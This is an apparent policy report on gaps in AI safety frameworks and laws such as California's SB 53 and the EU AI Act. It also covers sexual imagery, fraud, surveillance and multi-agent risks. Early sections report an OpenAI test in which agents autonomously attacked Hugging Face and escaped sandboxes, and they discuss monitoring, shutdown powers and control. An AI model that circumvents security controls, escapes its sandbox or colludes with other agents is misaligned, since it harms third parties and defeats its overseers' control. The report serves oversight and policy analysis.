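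Liability of this kind gives a company a reason to prevent attacks without requiring it to describe its precautions beforehand. That helps with risks no document covers, but the victim has to discover the attack and trace it to the right developer. Hugging Face discovered on its own that it had been attacked, but it needed OpenAI's help to trace the attack.

### Proposals to change SB 53

In August, OpenAI called for a stronger SB 53. Engadget reports that it wanted the law to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for better protection throughout development against models that circumvent internal security controls.

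Such a duty would have applied directly to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but it covers a fairly narrow range of conduct. Agents that fill a public wiki with messages don't compromise anything confidential, and a model that quietly spoils its developer's research may never touch another organisation's systems.

The proposal would also leave the developer to monitor itself. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, said that OpenAI's report on the attack is a stronger argument against self-monitoring than any his group could make. A legal duty to monitor would at least be enforceable, but the state would need access to the company's records to know whether the monitoring worked.

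In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that asked state agencies to recommend amendments. The order called for a definition of critical safety incidents that covers events like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI responded with detailed proposals, including these:

- Developers would report an autonomous cyberattack, a model's circumvention of its developer's controls or the theft of unreleased weights whether or not anyone was harmed.
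- The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training and those below the compute threshold.
- Developers would also report near misses, and would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.
- Cal OES could demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish its findings.
- Quarterly risk reports would replace the summaries of internal-use assessments and would also cover automated AI research.

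The Hugging Face attack would meet LawAI's definition on two grounds, as an autonomous cyberattack and as a circumvention of controls, without anyone having to judge how much it had raised the risk of catastrophe. The duty to detect incidents is just as important, because reporting deadlines under the present law start only when a company discovers an incident. A company can therefore reduce the number of incidents it has to report by looking for them less carefully.

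The likely objection to requiring a full report for every brief circumvention of a control is that Cal OES could receive more reports than its staff could read, and a serious warning might go unnoticed. OpenAI's review of past activity led it to notify dozens of third parties, and thezvi refers to many earlier sandbox escapes over several months. Developers could instead report minor events in batches, but someone would have to define "minor", and the company would again be judging which events qualified.

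California published its own recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards, and that independent testing should cover training and development as well as deployment. Developers would have to prepare verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

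According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would also disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design AI. These last two measures would address automated AI research, which SB 53 does not list as a risk.

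Officials could use the shutdown power only if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed. An order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. These limits address the worry that a mistaken order could cut off a service that many people and businesses rely on. An order against an internal model would disrupt fewer people, but the state would first have to know that the model existed and was dangerous.

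A shutdown order could not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which ended on 13 July, several days before OpenAI knew about it. The 48-hour reporting deadline would have made little difference. If OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July, its report would have been due by 22 July, a day after the company disclosed the attack publicly. Monitoring during the test could have prevented the breach, if OpenAI's estimate is right. A wider definition of reportable incidents would not have prevented it, but the state might have learned of earlier escapes in time to ask how OpenAI was monitoring its tests.

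The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators can propose bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). New York's RAISE Act will also take effect in January, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Kodama and Chen describe it as otherwise quite similar to SB 53, so the shorter deadline may not help much if the act's definition of an incident proves as narrow as SB 53's.

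### Changes to OpenAI's own documents

OpenAI could close its part of the gap without a new law. In its August report, it promised broader monitoring of models' chains of thought and ways to contain unsafe behaviour quickly. According to LawAI, OpenAI has also published a framework indicating that it is willing to share information about incidents voluntarily. OpenAI could also cover internal testing in its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework.

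The FGF matters more for enforcement. OpenAI has promised to assess the framework at least once every 12 months from the date SB 53 took effect, so the first Californian assessment is due by 1 January 2027. OpenAI also says it will consider incidents across the industry when deciding whether to update the framework. The most useful change would be to replace "in some cases" with a list of the internal models and kinds of testing that the framework covers, and to say who monitors those models during tests.

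## Harms below or outside the severity thresholds

Developers wrote their safety frameworks mainly for rare, very large disasters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that focusing on a subset of risks leaves less emphasis on others, such as unlawful surveillance and sexual imagery made without consent. A fake nude or a scam usually hurts one person at a time, so no single incident comes near the thresholds in SB 53 or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, even if similar incidents harm millions of people.

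Two of the 12 frameworks compared grade severity instead of setting one very high minimum, which evidently lets a developer include smaller harms. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, covers child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. It rates how likely and how severe each harm is in the setting where a customer will use the model. The chipmaker NVIDIA covers unlawful discrimination at scale and scores risks on five levels. A committee approves the assessment of any risk at the top level.

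### Sexual imagery made without consent

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis and sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the research group AI Forensics measured the scale of the problem. The table combines figures from The New York Times (2026), The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* and AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

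| Analysis | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 4.4 million, posted over nine days | At least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, probably sexualised women |
| CCDH | A sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million | 65 per cent sexualised men, women or children, or about 3 million in total |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, and 2 per cent showed people who looked 18 or younger |

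The CCDH's estimate covers 11 days and averages about 190 sexualised images a minute. It includes an estimated 23,000 images of children. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the CCDH used an AI tool to classify the images and did not look at users' prompts. The CCDH's total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist, and the number of victims is unknown.

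xAI's voluntary framework was little help here. It set its thresholds by scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities and reserved stronger safeguards for scenarios such as large-scale violence or terrorism. The EU Code's first appendix mentions intimate imagery only as a candidate for the open-ended process. On 9 January, xAI limited Grok's editing of existing images to paying users, and five days later X restricted its ability to undress real people. By then governments in several countries, including Britain and India, had opened investigations.

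Since 2 December 2026, it has been illegal in the EU to market or use an AI system to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers video and audio. It was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act. The Council and the Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

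*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes two ways a company that supplies an AI system can break the rule. The company can build a system to produce such images. It can also supply a general system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the images from it without significant technical changes. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of abuse.

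The ban would not cover many of the Grok images. It applies to images that show genitals, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts or sexually explicit activity, and the preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people that show none of these. A woman whom Grok depicted in a bikini would often have no claim under the ban, though she might have one under privacy or harassment law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two limits applies, so a "nudification" business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. The rule probably matters more for large developers. The law professor Philipp Hacker, quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), expects it to at least make them think harder about safeguards.

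The specialised sites will be harder to stop, particularly those outside the EU. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, though that is too soon to judge the law. The European Commission has also targeted the ways people find these services. Its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says it has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their services.

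The United States has focused on publication. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal helps a victim who knows about an image, but the European rule could prevent someone from making it.

### Emotional dependence and mental health

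Some people come to rely on a chatbot for company in ways that harm them, and some write to one during a crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations, 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amount to roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused any of the distress, since many of these people would have been unwell anyway.

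Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI tried to test for cause and effect in a four-week trial with 981 people, published in March 2025. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice modes, and to different kinds of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than the reverse. Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, have tens of millions of users. The security company SOCRadar, summarising the *International AI Safety Report*, mentions early evidence that a small subset of these users become lonelier or less socially engaged.

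OpenAI now tests for some of this. In the same October post, it promised to add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard pre-release tests. It reported that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired kind of answer in 97 per cent of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the tests and the definition of a desired answer. A good score is also weak evidence of whether months of talking to the model leave someone better or worse off. Measuring that would take a longer study of actual users.

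These tests are not part of the PF, and suicides among separate users would not add up to one incident under SB 53. California addresses them in a separate law, SB 243, which took effect on the same day as SB 53. Operators of companion chatbots must have and publish a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, then at least every three hours they must also suggest a break and remind the user that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has had a similar, shorter law since November 2025.

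Like a safety framework, SB 243 names a risk and requires safeguards and regular reporting of figures to the state, but it does not set a level of dependence at which an operator must change its product. For someone who talks to a companion chatbot for eight hours a day and never mentions suicide, the law's only protection may be a reminder, and an adult may not receive one.

### Fraud at scale

Criminals use AI to write messages, clone voices and impersonate people on video. Bengio and colleagues consider such harms well documented but find little systematic data on how common or severe they are. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2024 but did not show how much of that involved AI. In one of the largest known cases, an employee of the engineering company Arup paid about $25 million in 2024 after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. That loss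 was about a fortieth of the $1 billion threshold in SB 53.

AI changes the economics of fraud mostly by making each attempt cheaper. If one target in 10,000 sends a scammer $1,000, each attempt earns 10 cents on average. That is too little to pay a person to hold a long, friendly conversation with every target, but it may well be enough to pay for a model to do it. Personal scams that were once worth trying only on rich people become worth trying on everybody, and total losses can grow a great deal while the typical loss stays small.

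Fraud is already illegal, and some rules give companies other than AI developers a reason to prevent it. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers, up to £85,000, when a fraudster tricks them into making a payment. The AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, and systems already on the market before August 2026 had to comply by 2 December. But Bengio and colleagues warn that people can often remove or alter these marks, and professional fraudsters have a strong incentive to do so.

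Developers also forbid fraud in their usage policies and ban accounts that break the rules. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that used Claude to help people write messages for romance scams. Such reports are useful to investigators, but they describe selected cases and do not estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Readers therefore cannot tell whether fraud is growing or the company is getting better at finding it.

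### Surveillance

Governments and companies already collect far more messages and video than people can examine. If a city's residents sent 40 million messages a day, reading them all would take 5,000 people, each reading 1,000 an hour for eight hours. At 50 tokens (words or parts of words) per message, a model would have to process 2 billion tokens. Several small models cost about 10 cents per million tokens in 2025, so this would cost about $200 a day. Most people used to escape close attention because there weren't enough staff to monitor them, and that protection is disappearing.

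The harm from AI surveillance has no obvious unit of measurement. It can't be counted in deaths, and people may never find out that software has read their private messages. They may also stop criticising the government or attending meetings. There is no good estimate of how many people AI systems now monitor, but the size of some databases is known. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for a facial recognition database of more than 30 billion photographs.

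Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned several forms of surveillance, including the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security camera footage to build recognition databases. These bans mostly cover biometric data, so general privacy law has to cover language models that read messages. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, although much of the concern is about those systems. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, adds in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems whose use is prohibited in the EU.

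SB 53 does not list surveillance, and even if it did, its exclusion for lawful federal activity would remove some of the most important cases. Much therefore depends on companies' own usage policies. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The department, which wanted permission for every lawful use, then declared the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute suggests that a usage policy can restrain even a powerful customer, but that holding to it may be expensive. A company under such pressure could rewrite the policy without breaking its safety framework.

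### Interactions among many agents

Other harms are hard to assign to any one model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among groups of AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they have compatible goals but get in one another's way, and collude when they cooperate even though people want them to compete.

Harm can arise from interactions between programs much simpler than current AI models. On 6 May 2010, automated traders reacted to one another's sales, and US shares lost nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes before recovering most of it. In a simulation published in 2020 by Calvano and colleagues, competing pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude. Testing one of the algorithms alone would not have revealed the collusion.

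Developers usually test a model alone or in small groups, partly because the number of possible interactions grows so quickly with each added agent. The 1,200 or so agents in OpenAI's July test could form about 720,000 pairs, before counting larger groups. Those agents all belonged to one company, which could reconstruct what they had done. But if agents from five developers together caused a market crash, each developer would have only part of the record and could reasonably say that its own model had behaved normally.

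### Risk added up over many developers

In the RSP, Anthropic writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". A developer that assesses only its own models cannot tell how large the total risk is.

The combined risk is greater than the sum of the individual risks, because users can move between models. If four companies refuse to help with a scam and a fifth does not, the scammer uses the fifth, so the four refusals reduce the risk much less than those companies' test results suggest. Users can also divide a harmful task into harmless-looking steps and give each to a different model, so no company sees the whole plan.

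Competition can also weaken a company's standards. If developers count only the danger a new model adds beyond existing models, then once one company releases a dangerous capability, those that follow can claim to add almost nothing. SB 53 and the PF limit this argument, because neither lets a developer use a rival's current chatbot as the baseline. But the PF lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

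### Gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling or any person seizing power. According to the paper, institutions serve people in part because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Employers and governments therefore have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Voting and law also matter, but they work partly because the state depends on its population.

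If AI does more of the work, the state depends less on its citizens' labour. A company that replaces its staff to cut costs pushes its competitors to do the same. The state then draws more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, which gives it more reason to listen to those companies than to citizens. These effects reinforce each other, because people with less economic influence find it harder to win political protection for the influence they still have. Some countries that live on oil revenue give an idea of how a government behaves when it does not need its people's labour.

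Human oversight may erode in a similar way. SOCRadar's summary mentions experiments with thousands of participants in which people became less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes, especially when doing so took extra effort. An official who approves a model's recommendations is formally in charge, but after a few years of agreeing with them, he may no longer be able to tell when they are wrong.

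A framework that assesses one model at a time would not detect any of this. Each replacement can be sensible and safe, and there may never be a reportable incident or a model that crosses a threshold. Detection would require measurements such as workers' share of national income, which no model evaluation includes. The RSP's threshold for automated research mentions disruption to the global balance of power, but only when progress is fast.

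The argument is much more speculative than the evidence on fraud or imagery. Earlier waves of automation raised wages over time, and voters could tax AI companies and share the proceeds while they still have the power. A single developer doesn't set taxes or run elections, so it's also not clear what one should do. It can at least publish data on which work its customers give to AI, as Anthropic has done in its Economic Index since 2025.

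### Should severe-risk documents stay narrow?

There are good reasons to keep these harms out of a safety framework. Anthropic keeps the RSP narrow to stay focused, and a board that reviews fifty risks may give too little time to the one that could kill millions. Bengio and colleagues similarly dropped bias, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition of their report to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Capability thresholds also suit some dangers better than others. Delaying a release makes sense if a model might help someone start a pandemic, but a company can usually reduce fraud with better filters and faster account bans while the model stays on sale.

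Other laws already apply to most of these harms, and the people who enforce those laws often know more about the harms than an AI developer does. Legislators addressed intimate imagery directly by banning it, and the ban carries far larger penalties than SB 53.

The policies that are supposed to handle harms outside the severity thresholds tend to be much vaguer. Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids fraud, abusive surveillance and sexually explicit content, but its rules mainly apply to customers. If fraud with Claude increased tenfold, only the customers would have broken the policy. The policy leaves enforcement to the company's Safeguards team and sets no level of abuse at which Anthropic must restrict a feature.

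*Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (April 2025) describes Anthropic's broader approach to harm, which considers physical, psychological, economic and societal effects and effects on individual autonomy, and weighs factors such as likelihood, scale and duration. The approach covers nearly everything in this section, but as a way of thinking about harm rather than a set of commitments. It has no thresholds and does not specify who decides when a harm has become unacceptable. Anthropic also publishes figures from its research on societal impacts. In June 2025, for example, it reported that 2.9 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai were emotional in nature, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent. Anthropic has not published a rule for using such figures to make decisions.

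OpenAI's mental-health tests have the same weakness, because the company has published scores without saying what score would stop a release. Keeping the Preparedness Framework narrow would be easier to defend if the tests outside it had a passing score and someone were accountable for the results.

The argument that other laws cover these harms is weakest where a harm has no single cause. A fraud victim can go to the police, but no authority is responsible for adding up the risk from every developer's models. Anthropic itself thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must analyse their risks and whether those analyses are adequate. Such third parties could compare results across companies, which no developer can do with only its own tests.

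## When an uncovered risk is a neglected risk

A risk is neglected if it gets less work than its expected harm and the scope for reducing it would justify. A coverage gap means only that a developer's documents make no promise about a risk, so it does not show that the risk is neglected. A company may work hard on a risk that its documents never mention, or list a risk and do almost nothing about it.

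### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The concept comes from cause prioritisation, the study of which problems deserve the next hour of work or the next dollar. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed the standard framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It has three factors:

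- Importance: how much good it would do to solve the problem.
- Tractability: how much of the problem extra work would solve.
- Neglectedness: how little work people already do on it.

In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the factors formal definitions, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours adopted:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
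- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars spent

Multiplying the three cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because a dollar adds proportionally more to a small budget than to a large one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one risk kills 1,000 people in an average year and another kills 100. Solving 1 per cent of the larger problem saves 10 lives, and solving 1 per cent of the smaller one saves one. In both cases, a 1 per cent increase in spending solves 0.1 per cent of the problem. But people spend $100 million a year on the larger risk and $1 million on the smaller. An extra $100,000 is a 0.1 per cent increase for the larger risk, so it saves 0.1 lives (10 × 0.1 × 0.1). It is a 10 per cent increase for the smaller risk, so it saves one life (1 × 0.1 × 10). The extra money is therefore better spent on the smaller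 risk.

The example assumes that both problems are equally tractable, but tractability is often the hardest thing to know. People may do little work on a problem because others tried and failed, so a small budget alone does not make a risk neglected in the sense used here. And a risk that thousands of researchers work on can still be neglected if it is large enough.

### The argument from a gap to neglect

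Someone who finds a coverage gap and concludes that the risk is neglected relies on an argument like this:

1. If none of a developer's documents covers a risk, nobody at the developer has a duty to manage it.
2. A risk that nobody has a duty to manage gets too little work.
3. The risk is serious, and more work would reduce it.
4. Therefore, the risk is neglected.

Premise 2 is too strong on its own. The lack of a duty to address a risk might explain why it gets little work, but whether that is too little depends on how serious the risk is and how much it can be reduced. Premise 2 is better read as the claim only that such a risk gets little work, and whether that is too little is a matter for premise 3.

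### Duties outside the developer's documents

The first premise does not hold in general, because other laws and policies can create duties. The EU's ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies to a company whether or not its safety framework mentions such images. A company's usage policy can also give a team the job of stopping abuse.

Researchers have looked for places where such duties might be missing by comparing large collections of governance documents with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 types. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar texts, as they stood in March 2026. It reports that security flaws in AI systems, unreliable performance, loss of privacy and lack of transparency were among the most widely covered risks. The fewest documents covered AI welfare, multi-agent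 risks, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. "Governance failure" ranked near the top for coverage too, but the researchers warned on an older page of their *AI Governance Map* that the model did not understand that category well enough.

Hung and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 684 American federal documents. Security flaws appeared in 332 of them, and cyberattacks and weapons in 112. Concentration of power appeared in 21, only one of which covered it in detail, and AI welfare appeared in none. This only weakly confirms the larger study, because both teams used the same archive.

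Hung and colleagues also checked whether the documents mention the industries that experts consider most vulnerable. For each risk and industry, they converted the experts' vulnerability rating from a five-point scale to a number between 0 and 1, then subtracted the share of documents on that risk that mention the industry. For fraud, experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable", which converts to 1. Only 20 per cent of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the mismatch is about 0.8. Across all the risks, finance had the largest mismatch of the 14 industries.

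But finance is also one of the most heavily regulated industries, often under general laws that the collection leaves out. And the mismatch for fraud would reach zero only if every document on fraud mentioned finance, which nobody would want. Hung and colleagues therefore use the scores to rank industries, not to measure how much regulation is missing.

Counting documents shows what lawmakers and officials write about, but not how strong the resulting duties are. One short ban may require more of companies than 50 strategy papers do. Hung and colleagues' collection also includes proposals that never became law.

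The classification is also uncertain. The researchers' pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that runs the archive. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its model tends to overrate documents that contain general language about governance, which makes the low counts more trustworthy than the high ones. If a model with that tendency found only 21 documents that mention concentration of power, a careful human reader would probably not find many more.

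### Whether work depends on a duty

Risks that nobody has a duty to address will probably get too little work, because a developer that delays a model to make it safer bears the cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on who would be harmed by AI risks and who should address them. The experts answered in three anonymous rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, they saw the others' ratings and reasons and could change their own answers. They rated AI users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all of the 24 risks. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The people most vulnerable to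 these risks therefore mostly don't decide how much safety work is done.

Companies have other reasons to work on safety, however. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, considered three: a better reputation, regulatory compliance, and more useful products. They collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better ways of training models on human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful. Another 19 were about interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. None was specifically about safe interactions between AI systems. Delaney and colleagues doubted that companies would become much more interested in that subject, and thought progress might be slow unless governments, philanthropists or universities supported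 it.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at harms from products already in use. They gathered papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched the titles and abstracts for words related to particular risks. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they split the credit among those institutions. By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

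| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 53 |
| Audits and disclosure | 7 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 | 16 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 16 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 |

Companies published almost as many papers as universities on accuracy, where mistakes make a product worse. They published less than a sixth as many as universities on misinformation, where the harm often falls on people who aren't customers. This fits the idea that commercial interest can lead companies to study some risks without being required to, while other risks get little research.

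Lawsuits had less visible effect on research. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, developers faced nearly 30 copyright cases but had produced only two papers on the subject. A company in court has a reason not to publish research that the other side could use as evidence, so developers may have done more research than they published.

Public pressure can make companies act quickly. xAI and X restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026 after an outcry over sexualised pictures, but Grok had already produced millions of them by then. Such pressure usually follows harm, whereas a duty can require a company to act beforehand.

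These counts are imperfect evidence of neglect. Companies keep some safety research private, sometimes for good reasons, such as to avoid helping attackers get around a safeguard. Keyword searches also miss relevant papers. Strauss and colleagues found no company research on addiction or on forming relationships with chatbots, although OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published their trial on emotional dependence in March 2025, the last month of the sample. Both counts are also old, and Google DeepMind has since run its nine experiments on manipulation. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on controlling AI systems that a developer doesn't trust, but OpenAI now monitors its models' reasoning partly for that purpose.

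### Risks that are listed but poorly managed

A written commitment doesn't guarantee that a company does enough work on a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, meaning who makes and checks the decisions.

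Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the difficulty of the standard does not fully explain the low scores.

The weaknesses go well beyond missing categories of risk. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The researchers also found that measures against loss of control were badly underdeveloped, because companies typically described open research instead of specific safeguards. Cohere came last even though its framework includes harms that most others omit.

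A low score doesn't prove that a company neglects a risk, because the researchers scored written commitments, and a company that worked hard on a risk without describing its work would score badly. Loss of control is an example. Much of the research that Delaney and colleagues counted aims to make models behave as their developers intend. Companies appear to be doing a good deal of research on this risk while promising little about what they will do if the research fails.

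A duty to address a risk probably increases the work done on it, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for that work to happen. To judge whether a risk is neglected, an assessor has to look at budgets, staff, tests and safeguards, and most of that information is internal to the companies.

### Which omitted risks are serious and reducible

Saeri and colleagues also asked their experts how bad each risk could be over the five years to 2030. For each one, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios, one in which companies and governments continued their present practices and one in which they also made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

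The table lists the five risks the experts rated most severe and the number of federal documents Hung and colleagues found on each.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, present practices | Chance with pragmatic efforts | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% | 112 | 48 |
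| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 21 | 1 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 251 | 41 |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% | 91 | 25 |

The experts considered concentration of power nearly as dangerous as cyberattacks and weapons, but less than a fifth as many documents mention it. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included concentration of power, making it the second most common answer. By contrast, many documents mention competition between developers or states, but few describe what to do about it.

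The probabilities should be treated with caution because they come from specialists who rated only risks in their own fields, and such specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records do. Some of the ratings come from small groups, with as few as 34 experts in a field. The average severity of the top five risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so their order means little. The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts, so the survey doesn't help much in identifying risks small enough to leave out.

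The survey also does not measure tractability. Between its two scenarios, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell by more than half, and the chance from concentration of power fell by about two-fifths. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have imagined quite different efforts, and that a higher starting estimate has more room to fall.

The scenarios also assume that both governments and companies act, so they cannot show what a developer could achieve alone. Saeri and colleagues argue that inequality and concentration of power arise largely from market structure, which a developer's safety team cannot change. Premise 3 therefore needs to specify who could reduce the risk. A developer that cannot reduce a risk isn't neglecting it, although a government may be.

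Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to tell whether an uncovered risk is neglected. None of the 684 federal documents mentions AI welfare, but Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main results because the experts disagreed about whether they were rating harm to AI systems or to people. Without even a rough idea of how serious the risk is, nobody can say whether too little work is being done on it.

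### A test for neglect

An assessor who has found a coverage gap can ask four questions about the risk:

1. Does any other law or policy require someone to reduce it?
2. How much work are people actually doing on it?
3. How much harm would remain if they did no more than they do now?
4. Who could reduce that harm, and at what cost?

An uncovered risk is neglected if the remaining harm is large and someone could reduce it with effort or expense that is small by comparison. The first two questions help estimate the remaining harm, and the last identifies who is neglecting the risk.

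**Intimate imagery** was a neglected risk at xAI at the start of 2026. The harm was widespread, and xAI and X showed within weeks that they could restrict the feature. The EU ban has since given large developers a strong duty, so it matters much less that most safety frameworks omit such images. If regulators enforce the ban, the neglected risks will probably be the images it doesn't cover and the specialised websites that ignore it. The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues offers little help here because it puts sexual imagery in the same category as scams and plagiarism.

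**Harmful manipulation** is a closer case. The EU Code requires its signatories to assess the risk, and researchers have done more work on it since Strauss and colleagues made their count. In the expert survey, 22.1 per cent named disinformation and influence campaigns among their three greatest worries. But the effects of AI persuasion in the British experiments mostly faded within months, and nobody knows how much lasting harm to expect. Still, a basic test of persuasive ability might cost only a few thousand pounds, so even a modest chance of serious harm would justify running one on every major model. A developer that has neither run such tests nor decided what result would require stronger safeguards is probably neglecting the risk. Google does not fit that description, but whether OpenAI does depends partly on unpublished documents.

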